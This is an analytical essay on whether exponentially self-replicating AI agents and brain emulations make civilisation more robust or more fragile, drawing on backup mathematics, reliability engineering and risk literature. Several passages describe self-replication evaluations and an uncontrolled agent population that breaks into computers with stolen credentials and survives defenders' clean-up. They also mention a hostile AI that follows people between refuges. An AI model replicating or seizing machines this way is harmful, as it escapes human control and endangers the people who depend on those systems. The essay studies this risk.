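# Would exponentially self-replicating digital agents make a civilisation more robust or more fragile to catastrophe?

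## What the question asks

A digital agent is software that pursues goals through its own actions. Examples include the AI systems that companies now use to write code or find security holes. An emulated mind, a program that imitates a human brain closely enough to do a person's work, would be another, though nobody has built one yet. Both kinds are easy to copy, and an agent that can start copies of itself, each able to do the same, could produce a population that keeps doubling. Some writers expect such a population to make a civilisation harder to destroy, because many copies in many places are unlikely to all be lost at once. Others expect the opposite, because copies share the same flaws and compete for the same machines.

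### Copies, backups and self-replication

Two running agents are copies of each other if they started from the same stored design. The stored design, which is inactive, is a backup. Backups cost little to keep, but they do nothing until something starts them, so they help after a disaster only if hardware, power and some means of restarting them also survive.

Copies start out identical but may not stay that way. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman expects emulations of one brain to diverge after copying while still dealing with their "copy-relatives".

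An agent replicates itself when it produces more running agents that can do the same. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes this condition in one of its tests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an agent has to create and deploy copies of itself across a network of machines, and the testers then check whether a copy can repeat the task. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), a mathematical study of agent populations, uses a similar rule for counting agents. Moving or restarting an agent adds to the population only if the result is an additional active system that can help to add more. A controller and its helpers count as one agent if they act as one system. By this standard, a coding assistant that launches fifty helpers has not replicated itself if they all finish their tasks and stop.

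### Exponential growth and where it stops

Growth is exponential when a population grows in proportion to its present size, so that it doubles in a fixed time. For agents that each try to replicate on their own, Crawley and Tanaka write

dN/dt = N(κq − μ)/τ

where N is the number of agents, τ the time that one attempt takes, q the chance that it succeeds, κ the average number of agents that a success adds, and μ the fraction of agents that disappear in the same time. If κq is larger than μ, the population doubles every τ ln 2/(κq − μ).

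Suppose a replication attempt takes a day, succeeds four times in ten and adds two agents when it does, while a tenth of all agents disappear daily. Then κq − μ is 0.7 and the population doubles about once a day. One agent becomes roughly a thousand in ten days, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty. If the world's computers have room for a billion agents, they are half empty on the twenty-ninth day and full on the thirtieth. Having ten times as many computers would delay this by a little over three days.

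The equation holds only while computers and access to them do not run short, as Crawley and Tanaka state. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that hardware production can expand quickly as long as the output of the new machines pays for them, so the number of digital minds could grow exponentially or faster "until limited by other constraints". Physics sets the final limit. Because nothing travels faster than light and every copy needs some matter and energy, the number of copies can in the long run grow no faster than the cube of time (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012, *Indefinite survival through backup copies*). Under cubic growth, doubling the elapsed time multiplies the number of copies by eight, whereas exponential growth from a single agent would square the number.

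Exponential growth is therefore temporary. Its effect on the surrounding civilisation depends a good deal on whether somebody stops the copying while some machines are still unused, or the agents keep copying at full speed until none are left.

### Robust, fragile, catastrophe

A robust civilisation would probably keep its essential functions, such as feeding people, through a severe shock, or regain them afterwards. A fragile one would probably lose them for good, perhaps after a small shock. Neither word describes how often things go wrong. A country that has not had a power cut in forty years may be more fragile than one with weekly cuts, because fewer of its people own a stove and a lamp that work without mains power.

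One possible threshold for a catastrophe is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls civilisational devastation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he defines this as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts longer than a decade. He distinguishes it from existential catastrophe, which is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent ruin of its prospects. A world that has lost 15 per cent of its people still has most of its farmers, engineers and libraries, and it may recover.

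Spare copies and distant backups mainly help a civilisation recover from a catastrophe. They may make extinction much less likely while doing nothing to prevent a war or plague that kills a billion people. So an argument that copies make a civilisation robust can be right about extinction without applying to lesser catastrophes.

### A single invention, or the weight of many

Technology can endanger a civilisation in at least two ways, and self-replicating agents could do so in either.

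Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More precisely, it is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everybody condemns, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

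Bostrom illustrates this with an imagined history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Physicists try to keep the discovery secret, but they cannot persuade colleagues to keep quiet without explaining why. Governments close physics departments, and the dismissed students work out the reason. Governments then confiscate glass and batteries, but too late to save many cities. Bostrom thinks luck saved the actual world, because bombs need several kilograms of fissile material that is hard to make. He regards the hypothesis as open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

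Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that the urn need not contain a black ball. Enough white and grey ones will do, if each new technology leans on those before it. His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility rises until a shock large enough for complete collapse becomes almost certain. The simplest version of the mechanism is a system that needs all its parts. If part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the whole fails with probability

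1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ)

so that a hundred parts with a 1 per cent chance of failure each give the system a 63 per cent chance of failing.

His example is farming. An old family farm needed the family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and losing any one of them could eventually stop the work. But misfortune seldom struck every farm in the district at once, and neighbours could lend a horse. Modern farms all need satellite positioning, specialised chips, internet connections and remote servers, so one failure can reach all of them. They also lose their fallbacks. When its ordering software is down, a dairy farm that gave up its paper records may not know what feed it has or what it used to buy.

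Manheim says this ends in collapse only if simpler replacements are unavailable, failures are rare enough for systems to become too complex for anyone to repair, and failures either spread from system to system or start at a point that many systems share. Rarity matters because moderate spending on reliability removes the small breakdowns that would have given warning, so dependence keeps growing and the breakdown that eventually comes is larger.

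He argues from cases and economic reasoning, and does not measure how fragile the world was in 1950 or is now. He also concedes that engineers have deliberately made computer networks resilient, and that great abundance or better methods of foreseeing failure could reverse the trend. His claim of inevitability is therefore unproved, though the mechanism can still operate in a particular civilisation.

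An agent that anyone could release, and that then spread by itself, would resemble the easy bomb, since one malicious or careless person could cause a catastrophe. Agents that ran the irrigation, the ordering and the servers would endanger a civilisation even without malice, because everything else would come to depend on them. These two dangers call for different remedies. Bostrom looks to preventive policing and stronger global governance. Manheim accepts that effective governance might also help with fragility, but not that preventive policing or a narrower range of human motives would. He wants deliberate investment in technologies that promote resilience.

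### Members, workers and populations that nobody controls

Whether copying helps also depends on the agents' place in the civilisation, since they might be some of its members. Shulman and Bostrom consider digital minds with their own experiences and interests, whose survival would also be at stake in a catastrophe. Thresholds written for humans fit such minds badly, because an operator can delete one and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition. Economic pressure might make such replacement very frequent, so fifteen per cent of the population could vanish in an ordinary week with no loss of output. It is also unclear whether anyone has died, because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, an exact copy may be a new person or only another instance of the old one.

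If digital minds count as members, a civilisation could survive with its digital population intact and its human population gone. This could happen if companies go on producing minds until wages fall to what it costs to run a machine, since those wages may be too low for humans to live on. Intelligent life would not have gone extinct, but few human readers would call such a civilisation robust.

Agents may instead be workers that run power grids, farms and software for somebody else. Their survival then matters only as a means of getting the work done, and the number of surviving copies doesn't show whether that is happening. Losing every copy for a minute is only a nuisance if replacements start promptly. There can also be a disaster while a million healthy copies are running, if they all issue the same wrong instruction.

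The remaining possibility is a population that nobody controls. Crawley and Tanaka model agents that break into computers or misuse stolen credentials to set up more agents. Here, the agents' ability to survive attack is the danger. Botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines, are a cruder precedent. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, recalls botnets that were hard to shut down, in particular Mirai, which disrupted much of the internet in 2016.

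Mirai had no goals of its own, and the internet recovered from it. But if a self-replicating agent were lodged in the machines that handle a continent's payments, hospital records and grain shipments, defenders could clear nine tenths of the infected machines and the agents would be back to full strength after little more than three doublings. To do better, the defenders would have to switch off machines that everyone depends on. The agent population would pass any test of robustness while the people around it ran out of food.

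### Number, independence and rate of growth

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "many copies" as one property when it covers several: how many copies are running, how fast that number grows, and how independent the copies are. Copies are more independent the less the loss of one changes the chance of losing another.

If three copies each have a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed this year, and those risks are fully independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a thousand. If the copies are all in one building and the only threat is a fire that burns it down, the chance is one in ten, even with three thousand copies. Keeping the copies far apart protects against the fire, but not against a defect in the design they all share. Manheim even says that multiple copies of the same software typically provide no useful redundancy.

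Growth rate is a separate issue. A fast-growing population can replace its losses quickly after a shock, but it also uses up hardware quickly, which may itself be a shock. Safety in numbers does not obviously require exponential growth. Sandberg and Armstrong show that, if copies are independent, a number that rises only with the logarithm of time can be enough for a chance of surviving indefinitely. Fast growth may even make copies less independent, because the quickest way to add one is to run the same design on the nearest free machine, where it shares the previous copy's defects and power supply.

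### The two views

According to the optimistic view, no attack or accident in one place can end a civilisation whose minds and workers are copied across many. Each additional independent copy multiplies the odds against total loss. Exponential replication quickly brings the population to a safe size, and after a disaster it lets survivors restore in hours what a human population would need generations to rebuild.

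On the pessimistic view, the copies are much less independent than they look, so one defect or successful attack can reach them all, and their growth strains the systems that they and everyone else need to survive. Yamakawa, in *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, adds that exponential self-replication leads to uniformity, waste and conflict over resources. Large populations of agents are no longer hypothetical. Crawley and Tanaka report that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 at once on a single mathematical problem, a run the company described in September 2026. That figure doesn't show how independent the copies were, and the company still decided how many there would be.

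## How separate copies lower the risk of total loss

The case for safety in numbers rests on a short calculation. Suppose there are N independent copies of something, and each has a probability μ of disappearing in any given year. The chance that all of them disappear in the same year is then μ^N. If the survivors make good every loss before the next year begins, each year starts with N copies again, and the chance of still having at least one after T years is

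(1 − μ^N)^T

If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being lost in any year, and lost copies are replaced before the next year, the chance of avoiding total loss for 1,000 years is 0.004 per cent with one copy, 90.5 per cent with two and 99.9 per cent with three. The second copy makes such a difference because two independent accidents destroy both copies in the same year only about once in ten thousand years.

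Much of the benefit comes from replacing lost copies, as when two monasteries recopy a book for each other after a fire. If two copies replace each other, the chance that at least one exists after a thousand years is 90.5 per cent. Without replacement, at least one of the original copies has to last the whole time, and it would take about 54,000 of them to reach the same chance.

### Lasting indefinitely

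If the number of copies is fixed, all of them will eventually be lost. Three copies, each with a 1 per cent yearly risk of loss, have an even chance of lasting about 690,000 years, but only one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten million. Sandberg and Armstrong therefore ask how quickly the number of copies must grow to keep the chance of surviving forever above zero.

The chance that the population survives forever is the product of 1 − μ^N(t) over all years t, where μ is the yearly chance of losing any given copy and N(t) is the number of copies in year t. The product is above zero exactly when the yearly risks of total loss, μ^N(t), have a finite sum. Most of the danger then lies in the early years, and a population that survives them may never die out. Adding one copy a year is more than enough to keep the sum finite. If μ is 1 per cent and the population starts with one copy, the yearly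 risks are one in a hundred, one in ten thousand, one in a million and so on, and the chance of surviving forever is about 99 per cent.

Far slower growth will also do. Let N(t) = log_a(t), so that the number of copies rises by one each time the elapsed time multiplies by a. The risk in year t is then

μ^(log_a t) = 1/t^p, where p = ln(1/μ)/ln(a)

The sum of 1/t^p over all years is finite if p is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise. Logarithmic growth in the number of copies therefore keeps the sum finite if its base, a, is between 1 and 1/μ. If each copy has a 1 per cent risk of being lost each year, the base has to be below 100. With base 10, the yearly risk of losing every copy falls as 1/t², which has a finite sum. With base 100, it falls only as 1/t, which has an infinite sum, so the last copy is certain to disappear eventually.

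Copies come in whole numbers, so a practical schedule rounds 2.7 up to three. It might keep two copies for the first hundred years, three until year 1,000, four until year 10,000 and so on. Under the same assumptions, this schedule gives a 98.9 per cent chance of lasting forever and requires nine copies after a billion years. Even if half of all copies disappeared every year, a schedule that reached slightly more than thirty copies after a billion years would give some chance of indefinite survival.

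Even fewer copies are needed if their protection improves over time. If the yearly risk to each copy falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, a single copy will still disappear eventually. Adding a second makes indefinite survival possible, because the yearly risk of losing both falls as 1/t². If the risk to each copy falls faster than 1/t, even a single copy has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

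### How fast the survivors must copy

A population that starts with one copy and doubles every day passes thirty on the fifth day. Copies beyond the first few dozen add almost nothing to protection against independent losses, so that protection does not require exponential growth.

The survivors do have to keep copying to replace losses. On average a fraction μ disappears each year, which leaves (1 − μ)N(t). If the survivors must multiply by a factor R to reach next year's number, then R(1 − μ)N(t) = N(t + 1), and

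R = N(t + 1)/((1 − μ)N(t))

With logarithmic growth, N(t + 1)/N(t) approaches 1, so R falls towards 1/(1 − μ). For a yearly loss of 1 per cent, this limit is about 1.01, or roughly one new copy a year for every hundred.

Sandberg and Armstrong's printed formula has μ where it should have 1 − μ, apparently by mistake. Taken literally, it would mean that every surviving copy must become a hundred each year, and that safer copies need more copying. The printed and corrected formulas agree only when half the copies disappear each year. With the correction, the required rate of copying is far lower than the one they give, but it is still bounded and declines over time, as they conclude.

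Fast copying is still useful, because a population is most exposed while it waits for replacements. If lost copies are replaced within a day, a population of two, each with a 1 per cent yearly risk of loss, has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. That is slightly better than a population of three whose lost copies are replaced once a year. A civilisation can keep the ability to copy quickly in reserve while holding the number of agents constant.

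### Copies that share a fate

These figures assume independent losses. To see what happens without full independence, Sandberg and Armstrong consider M copies of which a fraction r always survive or perish together, while the rest remain independent. The group with the shared fate counts as one copy, so the yearly chance of losing everything is

μ^(1 + (1 − r)M)

If 90 of 100 copies share a fate, those 90 count as one, so the population is as safe as 11 independent copies. If the same fraction of 20 copies share a fate, the population is as safe as three independent ones. In general, when a fraction r of M copies share a fate, the population is safer than N independent copies if M exceeds (N − 1)/(1 − r). For a fixed r below 1, this threshold is roughly proportional to N, so logarithmic growth in the number of copies is still enough. If r equals 1, all the copies share a fate, and adding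 more does not reduce the risk of total loss.

Other patterns of correlation require more copies. If it takes N² correlated copies to be as safe as N independent ones, the number of copies must grow as the square of the logarithm of time, which is still very slow. If it takes exponentially many, the number must grow in proportion to time. The number must grow exponentially only if matching N independent copies takes a number that rises as the exponential of an exponential of N, and Sandberg and Armstrong give no example of a risk of this kind.

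All these cases assume that adding copies pushes the risk of total loss towards zero. Some risks have a floor. If every copy orbits the same unstable star, the millionth copy does nothing about the star. Suppose that, on top of the 1 per cent yearly risk to each copy, there is one chance in ten thousand each year of an event that destroys them all:

| Copies | Chance of lasting 1,000 years with independent losses only | The same with the shared risk added |
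|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 90.5% | 81.9% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 99.999% | 90.5% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 90.5% |

After the third copy, nearly all the remaining risk is shared by every copy, and adding more does not reduce that shared risk. Sandberg and Armstrong expect risks of this kind to dominate in practice, and they accept that beyond some point extra copies bring no advantage. The size of the shared risk then matters far more than the number of copies. It cannot be derived from their mathematics, so someone has to measure how often real copies fail together.

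Some shared risks come from the copying scheme itself. The program that checks which copies are still alive may fail to detect a loss or may install a faulty replacement. Sandberg and Armstrong would run several independent checking programs, with further programs to replace those, in a tree that adds levels very slowly. This doesn't protect against outside threats, and a large collection of backups might itself become a tempting target for terrorists. Their formula also counts only losses, so a copy that survives and sabotages the others counts as a success.

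### Resettling lost sites

Some species survive although every local group of them is doomed. Certain butterflies live in small groups around separate meadows, and a squall or a disease of the host plant can wipe out any one of them. Now and then the wind carries a few butterflies to an empty meadow, where they start a new group. In 1969 the ecologist Richard Levins introduced the name metapopulation for such a population of populations. His model follows p, the fraction of suitable sites that have a living group:

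dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − ep

Here e is the rate at which groups die out, and c is the rate at which a living group founds new ones when there are plenty of empty sites. If c is larger than e, the share of sites with a living group, p, settles at 1 − e/c. Otherwise it falls to zero. For example, if groups die out at a rate of 10 per cent a year and each could found a new one every two years, 80 per cent of the sites have a living group in the long run. If founding slows to less than one new group in ten years, every site eventually becomes empty, even though the rate at which groups die out has not changed.

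Permanent damage has a similar threshold. When a fraction h of the sites becomes unusable, the long-run share of occupied sites drops to 1 − h − e/c. In the example, the metapopulation dies out once 80 per cent of the sites are gone, because too few settlers find the remaining fifth, even though those sites are as habitable as before. Whether agents persist after a disaster therefore depends on how quickly they can restart data centres that fail later, as well as on how many data centres survived.

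Levins's equation ignores chance, which makes it too optimistic about a handful of sites, and it assumes that groups die out at different times. Contact between sites can also spread the cause of extinction. In the 1950s C. B. Huffaker kept plant-eating mites on oranges together with mites that preyed on them. In his simplest arrangement the prey died out, and then the predators did too. The two species coexisted when he changed the distances, put barriers in the predators' way and gave the prey routes to other oranges. Digital agents would need links that carry replacements but keep out whatever destroyed the originals. This is difficult if the cause was malicious software, because the replacements and the malware both travel as data.

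A proposal called "mitigation through modularity" applies the same reasoning to humanity. It aims to make disasters in different parts of civilisation less correlated, and to have surviving parts resettle collapsed ones faster than others collapse. For example, a city that strictly limits travel and imports might escape a pandemic, and a city that grows food without sunlight might get through the darkness after a nuclear war. Neither city has to survive both disasters if there is time to resettle the one that collapses before the next disaster. The approach looks at least somewhat useful against asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war and pandemics, but weak against stellar explosions and a hostile AI that can follow people from one refuge to the next.

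Refuges of this sort tend to be expensive, so few are built. Ecologists contrast species that protect a few offspring well with species that produce very many and lose most of them. A settlement on Mars or in Antarctica follows the first strategy, and digital copies would make the second affordable. A civilisation could put small installations in thousands of mines, ships and satellites and expect most of them to fail.

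Sandberg extends the idea to space in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He suggests that the best protection against bad luck is to have backup civilisations, so that if one crashes the others can "pick up the pieces, and resettle that part of space".

Neighbouring settlements might instead attack. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) argues that settlements around different stars would drift apart in ideology and technology, and that after a few million years one might wipe out another. On this view the danger outweighs the protection against astronomical events, because such events are predictable and the development of civilisations is not. But predicting a disaster helps only people who can escape it, which may require having somewhere else to live. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies to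 Phil Torres's bleak picture of conflict among space settlements and rejects it as largely flawed. Copies on one planet can reach each other in a fraction of a second, so resettlement is quick, but they are exposed to far more of the same disasters than copies around distant stars.

### Digital minds as insurance

Digital minds seem well suited to being kept as separate copies. *Whole brain emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for the technology, mentions backup copies and "digital immortality" as possible benefits for individuals, and a civilisation might benefit similarly. A digital mind could be sent to a refuge over a data link, without the vehicle, food and air that a person would need. Biological viruses can't infect programs, so emulated engineers could run power stations through a pandemic that killed or confined the human ones. A refuge for humans has to feed them and,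 over a long emergency, raise and train their successors. A digital refuge could keep thousands of specialists in storage and start them when conditions improved.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates about AI risk, records two speakers who argue that spreading copies of life beyond Earth makes it less likely that a single catastrophe ends all life. A related argument in the same debates is that machines could carry on the human legacy even if biological humans died. Whether that would count as avoiding total loss depends on what is meant to survive. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) leaves open whether humanity is extinct if only emulations remain. If the goal is for human beings to survive, digital survivors help only if they are able and willing to keep humans alive or bring them back, perhaps from stored DNA.

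Digital copies are not exposed to hunger or disease, but they depend on electricity, chips and, in most cases, networks. A family can live through a winter on stored potatoes, while a data centre cut off from the grid soon needs fuel and later spare parts. The hardware also wears out. If a disaster destroyed every chip factory and left a million working machines, and a tenth of those remaining failed each year, on average one would be left after about 130 years. Starting with two million would add less than seven years. The minds can move from broken machines to working ones, but unless new machines are made, they will be lost when the last one fails.

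This weakens the case for a purely digital civilisation more than the case for a mixed one. Humans and digital minds have different weaknesses, so a plague would spare the digital minds and a power grid failure would spare the humans, as long as the survivors could manage for a while without the other group. But if humans depend on digital workers for food and those workers depend on humans for electricity, losing either group could mean losing both.

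Cost also discourages variety among the copies. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that scanning a brain would probably take far more resources than copying the resulting software, so many emulations of one person would be cheaper than emulations of many people. If a scan cost a hundred times as much as a copy, a thousand emulations of one engineer would cost about 1 per cent as much as emulations of a thousand different engineers. A government that chose the cheaper option as insurance against catastrophe would get a thousand people with the same gaps in their knowledge, the same temper and a susceptibility to the same lies.

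### Whether emulation would add risks of its own

Separate copies offer less protection if creating them makes a catastrophe more likely. The summary of an article by Sandberg in *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes him as saying that preliminary work suggests emulations "could be a massively disruptive force". The article also discusses whether they could contribute directly to human extinction.

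In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) think emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Processors have become much faster since then, so some of that advantage has presumably gone. Eckersley and Sandberg also predict, with less confidence, that it would be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

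The safety of emulation also depends heavily on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if that time is easy to steal. Publishing the methods openly would make emulation safer if computers are secure, but might make it more dangerous if they are not. They tentatively favour openness because some arguments suggest that computers can be secured. They therefore do not claim that emulation lowers the overall risk of catastrophe. Security matters for backups too, since an attacker who can steal processing time can also take over the machines meant for restoring the dead.

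Emulations might also affect the danger from other kinds of AI. Some people hope emulations would be safer than other AI because people understand human minds better and because emulations would inherit human values. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, questions both reasons, because nobody knows how modified emulations would behave, and an emulation might be accurate enough to do profitable work but not to keep its original's values. The group also warns that work on emulation may produce brain-inspired AI, which it thinks is probably bad. However, according to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation research might not help AI research very much, possibly because copying a brain need not involve understanding its algorithms.

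Even a safe emulation project might only postpone the danger. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* raises the possibility that more capable AI would follow emulations anyway, so that humanity faced two dangerous transitions. If AI alone carried a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and the transition to emulation carried 5 per cent, developing emulation first would reduce the total risk only if it brought the later risk from AI below about 15.8 per cent. The sceptical memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* places most of the value in a narrow scenario in which emulations allow large reductions in risk and a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature. It rates both conditions as unlikely.

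Existing AI systems are files that a company can store in several places at little cost, so backups can already protect a civilisation's ability to do the work those systems can do, without waiting for emulation. But each additional storage site is another place from which somebody could steal a copy.

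## Why copies fail together

In the 1,000-year example, a one-in-ten-thousand yearly risk of an event that destroys every copy kept the chance of survival from rising above 90.5 per cent, however many copies there were. If c is the yearly chance of such an event and μ the yearly chance of losing any given copy to something else, N copies that replace their losses every year last T years with probability

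[(1 − c)(1 − μ^N)]^T

Adding copies pushes μ^N towards zero, but the chance of survival still cannot exceed (1 − c)^T. Only reducing c, the shared risk, raises that limit. In the example, halving c raises the limit to 95.1 per cent, and cutting c to a tenth of its value raises it to 99.0 per cent.

Nobody has run a society of digital agents long enough to measure c. But operators of nuclear plants and data centres record how often supposedly separate parts fail at once, and those records give some idea of what to expect.

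### Pumps that stop together

A common-cause failure is one event or defect that disables many copies at once. Reliability engineers can estimate its likelihood with the beta-factor model, the most basic one available according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from a maker of engineering software. In this model a fraction β of each component's failures comes from common causes, which disable every component in the group. The remaining failures strike one component at a time. If each component fails with probability Q, the chance of losing all n of them is roughly

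βQ + [(1 − β)Q]^n

The first term does not contain n, and the second shrinks so fast as n grows that it is normally left out of the model. In the 1,000-year example, β is about 1 per cent, because the event that destroys everything accounts for 0.01 percentage points of each copy's total yearly risk of about 1.01 per cent.

Nuclear engineers in the United States use a finer version, the alpha-factor model, which sorts failure events by how many components each one disabled. If n_k events disabled exactly k components in a group of m, then

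α_k = n_k/(n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an α_2 of 1.07 per cent for motor-driven pumps that fail to start. This means that in a pair of pumps, about one failure event in 93 disables both. Because each of those events stops two pumps, roughly 2 per cent of any one pump's failures are shared with the other. The 1 per cent in the example is therefore ordinary for well-maintained machinery.

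The share depends on the cause. α_2 is 3.5 per cent for pump failures caused by the surroundings, such as heat or debris, and 1.5 per cent for those caused by errors in design, installation or manufacture. Shared failures can also become rarer. The US database holds 164 common-cause events of all kinds for 1997 to 2001, about 33 a year, and 13 for 2017 to 2020, about three a year. Ma and colleagues point out that this decline makes the remaining risk harder to estimate, because there are fewer failures to count.

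Pumps wear out at different times, which keeps β low. Programs do not wear out, and many of their failures come from defects present in every copy from the start. Two copies that receive the same input and make the same random choices will make the same mistake, so β is 1 for such mistakes. The US regulator has asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating records could yield estimates for digital control systems, including redundant programs that do the same job.

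### What a correlated population is worth

Short of total loss, a civilisation will care what share of its agents is working on a given day. Let every copy fail with the same probability, and let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always fail together. If v is the variance of one copy's outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0, then the fraction of n copies that fail has variance

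v[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

For independent copies it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent copies that would be equally steady:

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, ten copies are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2, and a million are worth just under ten. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many copies there are.

The effective number measures how much the population's output fluctuates, but is a poor guide to extinction. In the 1,000-year example ρ is about 0.01, so the output of a million copies is as steady as that of about a hundred independent ones. But the yearly chance of all of them being destroyed is one in ten thousand, as it would be for two. Putting the effective number into the formula μ^N would understate that chance as one in 10^200.

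### A year in Google's storage fleet

Data centres keep several copies of almost everything, so their records show how well copying works in practice. In *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (2010), Ford, Labelle and colleagues analysed a year of failures in tens of Google's storage clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 servers. They counted two or more failures as a burst when each came within two minutes of the one before. Bursts accounted for 37 per cent of failures, whereas an unrelated failure had only an 8 per cent chance of falling in one.

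Servers go down within seconds of each other in a power cut, or one after another during a rolling reboot. The largest bursts of failures were concentrated in racks, the frames in which servers often share a power cable or network switch. But some of these bursts did not take down a whole rack, and may have come from a bad batch of parts or newly installed software.

Ford and colleagues then calculated how long a piece of data would stay accessible, on average, before all its copies were down at once. They compared this with the result for servers that fail just as often but independently. Converted from days to years, the results for copies within one cluster are:

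| Copies | Average time with the observed bursts | Average time if failures were independent | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 years | 1,400 years | 3 times |
| 3 | 19,000 years | 3.7 million years | 200 times |
| 4 | 380,000 years | 7.5 billion years | 20,000 times |
| 5 | 6.6 million years | 25 trillion years | 3.7 million times |

Most of these interruptions are temporary. If each piece of data becomes unavailable once every 19,000 years on average, a company that keeps a billion pieces in three copies each would lose access to nearly 150 of them on an average day. When Ford and colleagues checked their model against two real clusters, it was off by factors of about three and five, much smaller than most of the errors in the last column.

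Extra copies still help, because most bursts hit only part of a cluster and another copy may be on a server that stays up. Adding a fifth copy makes the average time to failure 17 times longer, though it would make it more than 3,000 times longer if failures were independent. The beta-factor model, in which a common cause disables every copy, would overestimate the risk here.

Faster replacement did little to keep data available in one storage scheme, which spreads data over nine servers and can rebuild it from any six. If servers failed independently, cutting recovery time by 10 per cent would reduce the time that data are unavailable by 19 per cent. With the failures that actually occurred, even a 90 per cent cut reduced it by only 6 per cent. A burst that takes out four of the nine servers within a minute leaves too few to rebuild the data, so replacing the first one sooner hardly helps.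 Self-replication helps a damaged population mainly by replacing losses quickly, and this result suggests that doing so achieves little when losses come in bursts.

Four copies of data last about 380,000 years on average in one cluster, but about 30 million years when split evenly between two data centres, even if restoring data from the other centre takes a day. Google Research's *Where does my data live?* describes an improvement of "many orders of magnitude" from using several centres. The calculation assumes that data centres fail independently, with no shared power plant or network link. Agents of one design would break that assumption wherever they ran, because a defect in the design would be present in every centre.

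A year of records from 2010 or earlier also cannot reveal an event that happens once in ten thousand years. Perspectives' *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, a commentary on the Google study, gives the example of the attack on the World Trade Center, which no amount of earlier history would have helped anyone model.

Over long periods, backups share threats that have little to do with disks. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker et al., 2006) lists obsolete file formats, slow attacks on the data and the instability of the organisations that pay for storage. An agent stored in a hundred vaults is lost in all of them if nobody can build a machine that runs it. Better hardware does little about these threats, and it may not even make the disks much more reliable. Baker and colleagues estimated that a drive costing fourteen times as much as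 a consumer model would suffer six bit errors in five mostly idle years, compared with eight for the consumer model.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Copies in different places can still all run the same faulty program. The obvious remedy is design diversity, or using differently built agents for the same work. Software engineers have tried this since the late 1970s, calling it N-version programming. Separate teams each write their own version of a program from the same specification, and the system compares the versions' answers, usually accepting the majority's. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate, conjectured that teams working separately would seldom make errors that coincide.

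The best-known test of this appeared in 1986. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes how students at two universities 3,000 miles apart independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile. The students tested their own work, and each version then had to pass 200 trial inputs. All 27 then ran on a million inputs drawn to resemble real use.

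The individual versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 700 inputs in a million. A three-version system fails when at least two of its versions fail on the same input. Such systems failed on 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with at most about 1.5 if the versions had failed independently. Using three different versions therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, rather than the nearly 500 expected under independence. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, but limited that claim to this program.

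Avizienis and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. They blamed a casual programming process, classroom programmers, weak testing and a specification only six pages long, and they argued that teams following a strict method would do better. Their own evidence was a study at UCLA in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

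Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. In their own experiment, many joint failures came from faults that had seemed unrelated, sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested for independence. They also thought its teams had less room to differ, because the specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms.

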